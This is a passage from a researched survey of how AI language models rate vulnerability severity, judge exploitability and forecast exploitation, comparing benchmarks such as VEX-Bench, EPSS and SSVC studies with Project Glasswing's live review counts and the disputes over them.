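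Dixit and colleagues consider the model's reading reasonable in both cases. Under CVSS, raters should assume a reasonable worst case when they estimate impact. But a rater who assumes the worst about every missing detail will rank vaguely described flaws above flaws whose reports state their limits. The effect is clearest on flaws that NIST rated low, where the model was off by 2.9 points on average. One of these descriptions mentions a heap overflow, a type of memory error that usually gets a high score, and explains in its last sentence why this one is less serious. The model based its score on the type of flaw and did not account for that explanation.

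Larger models make some of the same mistakes. Jafarikhah and colleagues found that their six models often rated vulnerabilities as needing no user interaction when they did need it, an error that always raises the score. When they asked GPT-4o why it had misjudged a small sample of CVEs, its answers cited missing information, ambiguous wording and habits from similar cases. A model's explanations of its own errors aren't reliable evidence, but these are consistent with the errors found.

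Jafarikhah and colleagues found no strong correlation between the length of a vulnerability description and rating accuracy. But Dixit and colleagues found that accuracy on severity levels was 61.7% for the shortest quarter of descriptions and about 74% for the longer half. The two findings are compatible if a description needs a certain minimum of detail and words beyond that add little.

Some errors come from arithmetic and are easy to avoid. Before training, Phi-3.5-mini gave a score that matched its own eight answers only 3.4% of the time. Having ordinary code calculate the score from those answers raised its accuracy on severity levels from 20.8% to 43.5%. But it also increased the average error from 1.58 to 2.08 points, because many of the answers were wrong.

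A model may also already know the published score. When Jafarikhah and colleagues added CVE identifiers to the prompt in a trial on 1,000 CVEs, accuracy rose sharply because the models could recall the official answers. They removed the identifiers for the main test, but acknowledge that the models may have seen some of the records in training. A distinctive description can also be enough to identify a flaw. On *OmniVul*, a benchmark that Kandalam, Duong and colleagues built on 2,000 Linux kernel CVEs, models with web search named the correct CVE 50–61% of the time when given the vulnerability, and a model that has the CVE can look up its published score.

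### Rating a fresh finding

A defender with a new finding has no finished description to rate, so someone first has to work out from the code who can reach the flaw, what access they need and what they gain. This is most of the work of rating severity. In the thumbnail example, another model that rated the finder's report from its text would probably repeat the 9.8, while the maintainer, who had seen only a crash, could justify 7.5.

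The facts needed to rate severity may also be far from the faulty line. The check that limits a page to administrators might be in another file or in the web server's configuration. Models are unreliable at judging such protections, as their results on AWS's Deception Benchmark show. A model that overlooks the administrator check would still be right that the flaw is real, but would rate it 9.8 instead of 7.2. A test scored only on whether the flaw is real would miss this mistake.

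OmniVul covers more stages of an analyst's work than the description-based tests, with 23 questions about each CVE. Kandalam and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, on 200 of the CVEs. The models' F1 scores for detecting vulnerable code were between 35% and 55%. They did well on surface details, such as the name of the faulty function, but struggled to explain how an attacker would exploit the flaw, and a severity rating depends on that explanation. These models are well behind the best of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to current capabilities.

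Evidence from live use better reflects the defender's task. In Project Glasswing, outside reviewers confirmed 62.4% of 1,752 findings as high or critical, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber. But live programs usually review the findings that a model rates as serious, so they provide little evidence about serious flaws that it rated too low.

### What a better test would need

A better test would use unpublished flaws, or at least flaws too recent to be in any model's training data, and would block web searches. OpenAI's private version of ExploitBench does something similar for exploitation. Each task would supply the source code, the affected version and a typical configuration, without a description that gives away the answers.

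Several people would then rate each flaw independently, from the same material and without seeing the finder's report. The test could compare the model's rate of agreement with each rater to the raters' rate of agreement with one another. It could measure little improvement beyond the human level of agreement. The median participant in the survey by Wunder and colleagues took about five minutes to rate a flaw from its description. At that rate, five raters could cover 300 flaws in 125 hours of combined work. Rating from source code would take far longer, which helps to explain why most studies use descriptions.

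A test builder could check some severity judgments without a panel of experts by preparing two versions of a program that differ only in whether the faulty page requires an administrator's login. Experts might disagree about the exact score of either version, but they would agree that "privileges required" should change from none to high and the other metrics should stay the same. A model that scored both versions 9.8 would have missed the login requirement, and one that also lowered the impact metrics would have changed ratings that the login doesn't affect.

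The results should also separate scores that are too high from scores that are too low. Two models could each be off by one point on average, but one that underrates critical flaws would be more dangerous to use for prioritizing repairs than one that overrates minor flaws.

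## Judging whether a flaw can and will be exploited

Besides a flaw's severity, defenders need to know whether anyone can exploit it and whether anyone will. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks on the internet, points out that an unexploited flaw in obscure software with a severity score of 9.8 is less dangerous in practice than a 6.5 that ransomware gangs are using.

"Exploitability" is a confusing word because people use it for three separate questions, each of which needs different evidence.

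| Question | Evidence for yes | Evidence for no |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone exploit the flaw at all? | A working exploit | An argument that rules out every possible attack |
| Can anyone exploit it in this deployment? | A working exploit against a copy of the deployment | Proof that attackers can't reach the faulty code, or that some protection stops them |
| Will anyone exploit it soon? | Reports of attacks, public exploit code, the history of similar flaws | A low probability, but never proof |

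The answers can differ for a single flaw. In the thumbnail example, a skilled attacker might be able to take over the dating site but have no way to reach the newspaper, and attackers may never try to exploit the flaw on either site.

### Why a failed exploit proves little

A working exploit proves that a flaw is exploitable, but a failed attempt to build one is much weaker evidence that it isn't, because the attempt may have failed for lack of skill, time or the right tools. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which a GPT-4 agent exploited 87% of a set of publicly known flaws and GPT-3.5 exploited none. A defender who took GPT-3.5's failures as proof of safety would have been wrong about at least 87% of the set.

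A failed exploit attempt is stronger evidence that a flaw is not exploitable when the model succeeds more often on exploitable flaws. Let *p* be the share of flaws that are exploitable, and *s* the share of those that the model exploits. After a failed attempt, the probability that the flaw is exploitable is *p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*). In ExploitGym, about 65% of the 898 flaws are exploitable with the usual defenses off, and Claude Mythos Preview exploited 157, or roughly 27% of the exploitable ones. A failed attempt by Mythos Preview therefore lowered the probability only from 65% to about 58%. Even if a model exploited 87% of the exploitable flaws, a failed attempt would still leave a 19% probability.

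A model might do better than this if it could explain why it had failed, but ExploitGym's grader gives no credit for correctly answering "not exploitable". *SCARVA* (2026), a study of flaws in software dependencies, raises the same objection to CyberGym and the older benchmark Cybench, that a failure to exploit a flaw looks the same as a correct judgment that it can't be exploited.

An attempt to exploit a flaw can fail for reasons unrelated to the flaw. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026) notes that building exploits with frontier models is expensive and that safety training often makes models refuse. A refusal provides no evidence about the flaw. The test environment can also cause errors. *Antiproof* (2026) describes a system that generates proofs of exploitability and runs them in a simulated environment. Its developers acknowledge that a target that depends on special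 hardware or an outside login service may be hard to simulate, which can make exploitable flaws appear unexploitable and the reverse.

Showing convincingly that a flaw can't be exploited requires an argument about the code. In the thumbnail example, the maintainer would have to show that no picture, including a damaged file that ends halfway through a row, can make the decoder stop before it crashes, which is as hard as proving that a report is a false alarm.

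### Reaching the flaw in a real deployment

Most programs rely heavily on other people's libraries, so companies usually have to judge whether a known flaw in a library affects their own software. Scanners such as GitHub's Dependabot compare the names and versions of a program's libraries with a database of known flaws and raise an alert for every match. An analyst then has to find out whether the program calls the faulty function, whether an attacker's data can reach it in a harmful form, and whether anything stops that data on the way.

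Reachability analysis checks whether the program can call the faulty function, which removes many false alerts. According to *SCARVA*, a tool called VulTracer eliminated 94% of the false positives of npm audit, a widely used scanner for JavaScript packages. But code can be reachable without being exploitable. The dating site runs the thumbnail decoder on every upload, so a reachability tool would keep the alert. If the site's servers sit behind a proxy that rejects pictures wider than 10,000 pixels, however, a picture wide enough to trigger the flaw never reaches the decoder. VulTracer doesn't check whether attackers' data can reach the flaw because tracing that data through a whole package ecosystem would take too much computation.

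A proxy can mitigate a flaw by keeping attacks from reaching it. Other mitigations leave the flaw reachable but make it harder to exploit. Operating systems, for example, load programs at random memory addresses, so an attacker who can overwrite a pointer doesn't know which address to put in it. A second flaw that reveals an address can defeat this defense. Analysts should therefore judge a flaw unexploitable if a proxy blocks every route to it, but only harder to exploit if the defense is randomized memory.

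*VEX-Bench* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can make this judgment, using 75 cases from 35 popular open-source projects in Java, Go and Python. In each case, the agent received the project's source code and the CVE identifier of a flaw in one of its libraries. It could search the web for details of the flaw, then had to decide whether the project was affected and, if not, why. Agents had to find a few important lines in projects with a median length of about 273,000 lines, whereas the deployment half of AWS's Deception Benchmark gave models the relevant material.

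Only 22 of the 75 cases involved a project that was actually affected. In 38 of the others, the program could not reach the faulty code, and in the remaining 15 the reason was the configuration, the environment or the absence of the faulty code. A model that always answered "not affected" would have been right 71% of the time. These are averages over three runs:

| Model | Affected cases recognized (of 22) | Unaffected cases wrongly flagged (of 53) | Cost per case |
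|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19 | 6 | $0.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 2 | $1.08 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15 | 5 | $0.08 |

Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were both just under 90% accurate, but GPT-5.5 missed about six affected cases and Opus about three. A company would usually prefer Opus's extra false alarms to GPT-5.5's extra misses, since the human experts needed only about 30 minutes to check a case.

The models were worse at giving the correct reason. GPT-5.5 had an F1 score of 74% when averaged across the possible reasons, and no other model exceeded 65%. A company needs the correct reason to know which changes to watch for after the verdict. "The program never calls this function" stops being true when a developer adds a call, while "the default configuration prevents it" stops being true when an administrator changes a setting.

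VEX-Bench is small, and its answer key consists of expert opinions rather than the results of attacks. When the five annotators independently labeled the same 15 cases, their agreement beyond chance was 0.667, where 1 is perfect. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed on criteria, so the remaining labels are probably more consistent. However, an expert who misses a route to the faulty code will still mark a vulnerable project as safe.

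### HackerOne's validation test

Bug bounty platforms face a related problem, because the person reporting a flaw has a financial reason to exaggerate what an attacker could do with it. *GPT-5.5 vs Claude Opus 4.7 vs Sonnet 4.6*, by Prins, Wijpkema and Mazlumoglu of HackerOne, describes a 2026 test of how well the three models validate reports for the company.

One part of the test used 38 cases of vulnerable code and its repaired versions, taken from public CVEs in C and C++ projects. An agent traced the code and gave a verdict on whether an attacker could exploit it. With a generic prompt and few tools, every model was right more than 80% of the time, and the best model gave only one more correct verdict than the worst.

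Three-quarters of the errors were common to two or more models, so majority voting barely helped. The hardest task was deciding whether a patch had fully removed a flaw. All three models misjudged one vulnerability because the code contained a check that looked adequate but wasn't, like the one in the Android audio driver.

Prins and colleagues then improved the tooling by telling the agent to compare the code before and after the patch and giving it better ways to navigate the code. Accuracy rose to 98% whichever model they used, and they concluded that tooling now matters more than the choice of model.

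This is a small test by a vendor, HackerOne, which sells the kind of tooling it found decisive. The improvement amounts to about seven fewer errors in 38 cases. Prins and colleagues measured it on the benchmark whose errors had guided the changes, so accuracy on new cases could be lower. The models may also have seen these public CVEs in training. Telling vulnerable code from its patched version is closer to judging whether a flaw exists than to judging what an attacker could do with it.

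The other part of the test, on reports about a real web application, involves exploitability more directly. One report described a working server-side request forgery, a flaw that lets an attacker make the server fetch an address the attacker chooses. It also claimed that the attacker could then run code on the server by feeding it malicious stored data, but the application's framework made that last step impossible.

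Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 recognized that the request forgery worked but the rest of the chain did not, and gave the report partial credit. Opus 4.7 found three independent reasons why the chain fails and rejected the whole report. Prins and colleagues prefer Opus's verdict because they think partial credit gives the triage team a less clear answer. But a company that closed the report as invalid would leave a real flaw, the request forgery, in place. If it followed the other two models, it could fix the forgery and lower the severity. Opus analyzed the chain more thoroughly, but its verdict overlooked that the company still had a flaw to fix even though the claimed attack was impossible.

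GPT-5.5 was also less consistent. It called one confirmed request forgery "Fabricated" on one run and "Valid" on a second run with identical inputs. Both Claude models gave the same verdicts every time. With more reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 matched Opus's accuracy on complex reports, but it needed an average of 85 tool calls per report, compared with 16 for Opus.

### Forecasting attacks

Attackers don't exploit most of the flaws they could. Jacobs (2025), in *Introducing EPSS Version 4*, reports evidence of exploitation for around 12,000 vulnerabilities a month, out of several hundred thousand published ones. To judge which flaws attackers will use next, defenders can consult catalogues of past exploitation and forecasts of future exploitation.

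The best-known catalogue is CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities list, or KEV. To add a flaw, CISA requires a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of active exploitation and a clear way to fix the problem. A flaw on the list therefore deserves urgent attention, but its absence from the list is weak evidence that nobody is exploiting it. *ThreatLens* (Motamedi Sedeh, Shahrivar and colleagues, 2026) found a median of 639 days between a flaw's publication and its addition to KEV. Some of that delay occurs because attackers often take up old flaws, and some because people take time to detect and report attacks.

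Every day, FIRST's Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit each published CVE within the next 30 days. A machine-learning model calculates this from the vendor, the age of the flaw, words in its description, its CVSS metrics, online mentions and public exploit code. The inputs also include attacks observed by intrusion detection systems and honeypots, which are decoy machines set up to attract attackers, according to *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026). FIRST does not release the underlying data or the model, according to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), so outsiders cannot fully check the forecasts.

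A critique from CERT/CC stresses that a probability is useful only if the reader knows which event and period it covers. EPSS estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw somewhere in the next 30 days, not the chance that they will attack a particular company. If a flaw kept an EPSS score of 5% for a year, the probability of exploitation at some point in that year would be 1 − 0.95^(365/30), or about 46%. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* uses this kind of extrapolation but calls it naive because scores change.

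Teams can compare ways of choosing what to fix by their coverage and efficiency. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) defines coverage as the share of exploited flaws that a team prioritizes, and efficiency as the share of prioritized flaws that attackers exploit. These are recall and precision for predicting exploitation rather than for detecting real flaws. Workload is the share of all flaws that the team prioritizes for fixing. If the base rate of exploitation is *b*, then efficiency = coverage × *b* / workload, so at a fixed workload, doubling coverage also doubles efficiency.

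Jacobs compared EPSS with the common rule of fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7.0 or above. That rule caught 74.7% of exploited flaws but required teams to fix 50.7% of all CVEs, and attackers exploited only 5.9% of the flaws it selected. With a threshold of 5.5%, EPSS caught the same share of exploited flaws while selecting 5.9% of all CVEs, and attackers exploited 47.3% of the flaws it selected.

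FIRST has since released a better version. Version 5 came out in June 2026 and covers more than 318,000 CVEs, according to *EPSS V5 Is Here* by Empirical Security, the company that trains the model. Version 5 scored 0.633 on a measure of how well it ranks exploited flaws above others, compared with 0.514 for version 4 and about 0.025 for random guessing.

EPSS still misses some attacks. SCADA StrangeLove (2025), a security blog, cites MongoBleed, a flaw that was in KEV and under confirmed attack while its EPSS score was close to zero. The blog argues that EPSS works well for attacks visible at scale and poorly for quiet, targeted ones. It also criticizes the choice of thresholds, because teams that fix everything above 0.1% would have to fix nearly a quarter of a year's CVEs, while teams that fix only those above 10% would miss half of KEV.

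False signals could also distort the forecasts. *FORGE* (2026) objects that EPSS relies on the existence of exploit code without checking that it works, apart from what data partners supply. This may matter more as language models make it easier to publish convincing exploits that don't work. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Compute-Budgeted Exploitability Evidence Graphs for Prospective Vulnerability Triage*, warn that an attacker could plant discussions or exploit code to raise or lower a flaw's apparent risk. They suggest trusting evidence more when independent sources agree.

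Anthropic has advised security teams to fix flaws in KEV first, then everything above a chosen EPSS threshold. Empirical Security's *Anthropic Is Right About EPSS. That Still Leaves the Hard Part* endorses this advice but points out that EPSS has no data on what a company runs, which systems attackers can reach or what protections exist. Empirical Security sells models that use such data, so it has a reason to emphasize the gap. The limitation is real, though, because a flaw with a 90% EPSS score is no danger to a company that doesn't run the affected software.

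### Language models as forecasters

Empirical Security's 2025 *Benchmarking LLMs on the Vulnerability Prioritization Task* tested language models on the same forecast that EPSS makes. An agent retrieved each CVE's public record, put it in the prompt and asked the model for the probability of exploitation within 30 days. GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 each scored a sample of 50,000 CVEs.

Empirical Security then calculated what share of exploited flaws a team would fix if it had time for only 10% of all flaws. The table applies the results to an invented company that has 1,000 open flaws and can fix 100 of them. Attackers will exploit 40 of the 1,000.

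| Method | Exploited flaws among the 100 fixed | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4 | 10% | 4% |
| GPT-4o mini or Claude 3.7 | 8 | about 20% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 14 | about 35% | 14% |
| EPSS | 32 | about 80% | 32% |
| Empirical Security's commercial model | 38 | 95% | 38% |

Two of the language models did only about twice as well as random choice. All three tended to overestimate the probability of exploitation, but they often underestimated it too. Their estimates also took only a few distinct values, which left many flaws tied in the queue.

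Empirical Security has an interest in this result, since it helped create EPSS and sells the model that ranked first. The comparison also favors EPSS, which uses data on attacks, while the language models saw only the public CVE record. It shows that a language model cannot replace EPSS using only a written description, but it doesn't test how well a model would forecast if it also had the EPSS score and current reports of attacks. The three language models are also far behind those of late 2026, and the company described them as rather cheap.

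Scoring the sample with all three models cost $2,400. Empirical Security calculated that scoring 250,000 CVEs every hour would cost $288,000 a day, but EPSS updates only once a day, and at that rate the models would cost $12,000 a day. That is still expensive, since EPSS is free and its forecasts are better.

Newer forecasting tests take more care to withhold information from after the forecast date. Once attackers exploit a flaw, people publish exploit code and write about the attacks, so a test that includes this material measures hindsight. Alpay and Alpay tested the same kind of system with and without this safeguard. When they mixed old and new CVEs and did not filter the evidence by date, the system appeared to find 8.5 times as many later-exploited flaws in its top 50 as when they trained it on earlier CVEs and gave it only evidence available at the time of the forecast. A language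 model trained after an attack may also reproduce what its training data said about the attack instead of forecasting it.

For each week, Motamedi Sedeh and colleagues also had their system rank CVEs that were not yet in KEV, using only evidence available by then. They counted how many of the flaws that CISA added to KEV in the next 30 days were in the top 20.

| Method | Share of future KEV entries in the weekly top 20 |
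|---|---|
| CVSS score | 19.3% |
| EPSS score | 24.7% |
| Word-counting classifier | 61.7% |
| Neural network that reads the evidence as text | 75.6% |
| Logistic regression on a few numerical features | 80.0% |

Logistic regression, a standard statistical method and the simplest approach to the data, performed best. It combined inputs such as the numbers of security advisories and public exploits, and the EPSS and CVSS scores. In February 2026, it ranked a Microsoft SharePoint flaw, CVE-2026-20963, ninth for the week, 30 days before CISA added the flaw to KEV. EPSS ranked it 166th.

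The comparison with EPSS is not entirely fair, because Motamedi Sedeh and colleagues trained their system to predict entry into KEV, while EPSS predicts exploitation of any kind. A flaw that attackers exploited but CISA never listed would count as a mistake for EPSS. The weekly pools were also much smaller than a real backlog. Their median size was 510 CVEs, because the researchers kept only 50 other flaws for each future KEV entry. A top 20 chosen from hundreds of thousands of CVEs would catch far fewer future KEV entries.

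Neither of these newer studies tested a general-purpose chat model, so they don't show whether current models forecast better than those of 2025. *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* found that few studies check whether language models' probabilities match how often exploitation occurs. It calls for a public benchmark in which models train on earlier flaws and are tested on later ones, with a fixed period for observing attacks.

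None of these forecasts helps a maintainer with an unpublished finding, which has no CVE identifier, EPSS score or history. The maintainer could still consider how easily someone else would find the flaw. If several people independently report it after running the same AI model, attackers with access to that model could probably find it too, so duplicate reports are some evidence that a flaw is urgent.

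### Turning judgments into an action

SSVC gives defenders a recommended action instead of a score. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute developed it in 2019. In CISA's version, an analyst answers four questions about a flaw, and a decision tree converts the answers into an action:

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Exploitation: is there evidence of attacks? | None, public proof of concept, active |
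| Automatable: could attackers reliably automate the attack? | No, yes |
| Technical impact: how much control would the attacker gain? | Partial, total |
| Mission and wellbeing: how badly would it hurt the organization and people's health or safety? | Low, medium, high |

Each of the 36 possible combinations of answers leads to one of four outcomes. "Track" means fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, and "Track*" means the same but with closer monitoring. "Attend" means involving supervisors and fixing it sooner, and "Act" means involving leadership and fixing it as soon as possible.

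For example, suppose a country's only electricity generating company runs network equipment with CVE-2018-0151, a flaw that lets attackers run their own code remotely. Attackers have exploited it, so the first answer is "active". They need no login, so they can automate the attack, and running their own code gives them total control. A power failure could endanger lives, so the answer on mission and wellbeing is "high". These answers lead to "Act". A small-town leisure centre with the same equipment would answer "low" to the last question and get a less urgent outcome.

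SSVC, EPSS and CVSS measure different things, so they often disagree. *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026) describes a study by Koscinski and colleagues that applied the three systems and Microsoft's Exploitability Index to 600 flaws in Microsoft products. Only five flaws ranked in the top 100 of all four. A benchmark that used one of these systems as its answer key would often penalize a model for agreeing with one of the others.

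*Prompting the Priorities* (Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 on SSVC. The models received information on 384 CVEs and answered the four questions. Ordinary code then followed the decision tree, so that the researchers could trace every outcome to the models' answers. They tried 12 prompting techniques, including worked examples, step-by-step reasoning, self-criticism and role-playing. With three trials and three imaginary organizations for each flaw, this came to 165,888 queries.

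CISA's published answers served as the reference for the first three questions. Gemini achieved the best result, an F1 score of 0.79 on exploitation, when its prompt included examples with step-by-step reasoning. Prompts with examples generally worked better than those without. No model scored above 0.66 on whether attackers could automate the attack or on technical impact, and the highest score on mission and wellbeing was 0.43.

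Al Haddad and colleagues compared the resulting actions with the reference using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Kappa is (*o* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), where *o* is the observed agreement and *c* the agreement expected by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For the electricity company, the models' kappas were only 0.06 to 0.10. With partial credit for near misses, only DeepSeek reached "fair" agreement.

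All four models overrated risk more often than they underrated it. Gemini was the only one that gave more correct outcomes (about 22,200) than overly urgent ones (about 11,900), but it underrated flaws more often than the others did. Models that label too many flaws "Attend" or "Act" would recreate the problem SSVC is meant to solve, because a team can't give every flaw special attention.

Part of the disagreement may come from the test. CISA doesn't publish answers on mission and wellbeing because they depend on the organization, so Al Haddad and colleagues assigned one answer to each imaginary organization: "high" for the electricity company, "medium" for a supermarket chain and "low" for a leisure centre. A model would therefore be marked wrong for reasoning that a minor flaw in a photo-editing program wouldn't threaten the electricity supply. All four models were also inexpensive and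 are now well out of date.

Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2026) followed up with *A Temporal Paradox in Software Vulnerability Prioritization*, which tested whether three of the models did better on flaws they could have seen in training. The study compared 192 CVEs published before the models' training data ended with 192 published afterward. The models tended to do better on the newer flaws, which is evidence against the suspicion that they were reciting answers from memory. Al Haddad and colleagues suggest that outdated early reports in the training data confused the models about older flaws. Alternatively, the newer flaws may have been easier to classify, for instance because fewer had any sign of exploitation.

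## What live bug-hunting programs show about AI triage

Most triage benchmarks reuse published flaws, but programs that run AI models on current software find new ones. Someone has to check whether each finding is correct before it is fixed, and the results of those checks provide an unplanned test of the model's judgment.

### Project Glasswing's counts

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic searches a project for bugs. The model ranks the project's files from 1 to 5 by how likely each is to contain an interesting bug. Many copies of the model then start from different files, read the code, run the program and write up what they find, with a proof-of-concept exploit. Another copy triages each report by checking whether it is "real and interesting", which includes dropping genuine bugs that would affect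 almost nobody.

People check part of what remains. One of six outside security firms, or occasionally Anthropic itself, reproduces the finding and rates its severity again. In May 2026, Anthropic published these counts for more than 1,000 open-source projects:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Reviewed by people, from those 6,202 | 1,752 |
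| Valid | 1,587 (90.6% of those reviewed) |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 (62.4% of those reviewed) |

The reviewers therefore accepted 493 findings as real but rated them below high severity. The model was usually right that a flaw existed, but it overrated the severity of 31% of the valid findings.

A precision of 90.6% is far above the 17% that the best model achieved on SASTBench's scanner alerts, but the tasks are very different. Mythos Preview could run the software, and the bugs that Carlini and colleagues describe are mostly memory errors, which a sanitizer can confirm. They say this check separates real bugs from hallucinations perfectly. When they used it with the older Opus 4.6, all 112 bugs they sent to Firefox were real. Much of the precision may therefore come from the sanitizer.

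The counts also omit the reports that the final copy of the model discarded, so if it rejected a serious flaw as too obscure, that would not be counted as a mistake. Anthropic could estimate how often this happens by sending the firms a random sample of the discarded reports along with the accepted ones.

The program has grown since May. By November 2, Anthropic's (2026) dashboard listed 37,966 candidates from Mythos Preview and other Claude models. The firms had reviewed 6,376 findings of all severity levels and accepted 6,009, or 94.2%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers and knew of patches for 629.

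About five in six candidates had not yet had any outside review. With human review still the bottleneck, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduces OSS Scanner, which scans projects for free if their maintainers sign up. Anthropic also sends many findings straight to maintainers, sometimes at their request, so the maintainers are the first people to triage them. These findings made up 3,225 of the 5,087 reports and, according to the dashboard, may include false positives.

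### How far reviewers agree on severity

The May result was surprising given the figures in the April write-up. Carlini and colleagues reported in April that expert contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports, matching its severity rating exactly in 89% of cases and coming within one level in 98%. They wrote that if this held for the remaining reports, there would be over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more high-severity ones.

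The April and May figures measure agreement differently, and May's method should have produced the higher figure. If a reviewer lowers a flaw from critical to high, that counts as a disagreement under the April method but as a confirmed high or critical flaw under the May method. Yet only 69% of the valid findings in May kept a high or critical rating.

The choice of findings probably explains more, because Anthropic sent the bugs that looked most serious to reviewers first, so the 198 likely included the clearest cases. If all 198 were rated high or critical and were among May's 1,587 valid findings, at most about 66% of the others kept such a rating. A team that had used the April figure to plan its repairs would have greatly overestimated the number of urgent bugs.

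The November dashboard compares the model's ratings with the firms' ratings for 1,868 findings:

| Model's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

The ratings match exactly in 88.0% of cases, which looks like a return to the April level. The model's critical ratings were the least reliable. The firms agreed with only 170 of the 302 (56%), compared with 96% of its high ratings.

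The firms downgraded only 57 findings in this table from high or critical to medium or low, but by May they had already downgraded 493. Unless they later revised those ratings, at least 436 of the downgraded findings are missing from the table. The table covers only findings on Anthropic's public ledger, which lists flaws the company has reported or plans to report, and the company prioritizes serious ones. Downgraded findings were therefore less likely to be included, so the 88.0% probably overstates how well the model rates severity across everything it finds.

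Unlike the May counts, the table includes evidence of serious flaws that the model rated too low. The firms raised 38 of its 438 medium and low ratings (about 9%) to high or critical. If the same share held for the 16,817 candidates that Mythos Preview rated medium or low in May, the model would have underrated nearly 1,500 serious flaws. The real number is probably smaller, because serious findings are more likely to reach the ledger and because some of the candidates are false. Reviewers would need to check a random sample of these candidates to estimate how much smaller.

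Maintainers' severity ratings differ from the model's more than the firms' ratings do. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares ratings for ledger findings that both the model and maintainers had rated. The model rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers must have downgraded at least 44% of the findings that the model rated high or critical.

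Anthropic's explanation is that maintainers often apply project-specific rules that the model does not have when it rates a flaw. It thinks the firms' ratings tend to be lower than the model's for the same reason. Garrity, a researcher at the vulnerability-intelligence company VulnCheck, suspects the cause is a generic prompt written by someone without expertise in severity. Both explanations could be right, and either problem would be easier to fix than a failure to understand the code. Outsiders cannot check because the ledger gives severity levels without the CVSS answers behind them, as Garrity (2026) complains in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*. Without those answers, a reader cannot tell whether the model misjudged who could reach a flaw or what an attacker would gain.

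The maintainers' ratings are not a neutral standard either, because they exist only for flaws that a maintainer has rated, usually in a public advisory, and a project may prefer not to advertise a critical flaw in its own software.

### Disputes over the numbers

Anthropic's "true positives" include real bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainer will probably never fix, for instance because the code is not normally reachable. The company says it relies on the firms' verdicts because it learns the maintainers' opinions only later, and it accepts that a firm may sometimes be wrong.

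In November, the program corrected its counts because many findings it had reported to maintainers duplicated its other findings. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), it stopped counting the duplicates, which lowered three of its totals. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts about 1,654 duplicates on the ledger, up from two in September. That is more than a fifth of the ledger's 7,349 entries.

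VulnCheck thinks the increase confirms its warning that other people would find the flaws while Anthropic waited to report them. That does happen, and Garrity had earlier found that maintainers had patched 18 flaws before Anthropic told them. But Anthropic labels a finding "duplicate" in its ledger only when it matches another of its own findings, and marks it as withdrawn when it repeats a known issue. In the German *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) checks VulnCheck's analysis against the dashboard and also concludes that the figures do not support the interpretation behind some of the criticism.

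Even on the corrected reading, Anthropic sent maintainers many findings without noticing that they repeated others, although it had models, outside firms and full access to every report. Starting each copy of the model from a different file makes repeats less likely, but several copies can still report the same mistake in a shared function. The 37,966 candidates, which Anthropic defines as distinct crashes or hypotheses before any triage, may therefore describe considerably fewer flaws.

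VulnCheck also emphasizes the number of fixes, and *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) repeated its figure of 217. The dashboard's figure of 629 is probably more complete, since the ledger hides most details of a finding until its disclosure window closes. Even so, maintainers had patched only about 12% of what Anthropic had reported. That share could be low even if the reports were correct, because a serious bug takes two weeks to patch on average, according to Anthropic, and maintainers have other work.

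In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) objected in June that there was something "fishy" about data that outsiders had to take on trust. The ledger partly addresses this objection because Anthropic publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding's details before the details themselves, so anyone can later confirm that the company did not alter them. The fingerprints cannot show whether a firm judged a finding correctly, and Anthropic hired the firms that grade its model. Those firms may well be scrupulous, but curl's maintainers, who had no such contract, were stricter.

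The program's design also limits what can be concluded from the percentages. Anthropic chose which projects to scan and favored software that much of the internet depends on. Nobody recorded how often the model examined safe code and correctly left it alone, so the false positive rate can't be calculated. The percentages measure only precision, which could fall in well-maintained projects. Cloudflare, a partner in the program, considers the model's false positive rate better than that of human testers, but Anthropic's update gives no number for either.

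### curl before the good reports

curl, a tool and library for transferring data that runs in billions of installations, has one of the best-documented records from the receiving side. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, publishes figures on the reports it gets. Its bug bounty began in April 2019 and, as Stenberg, in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, recounts, paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

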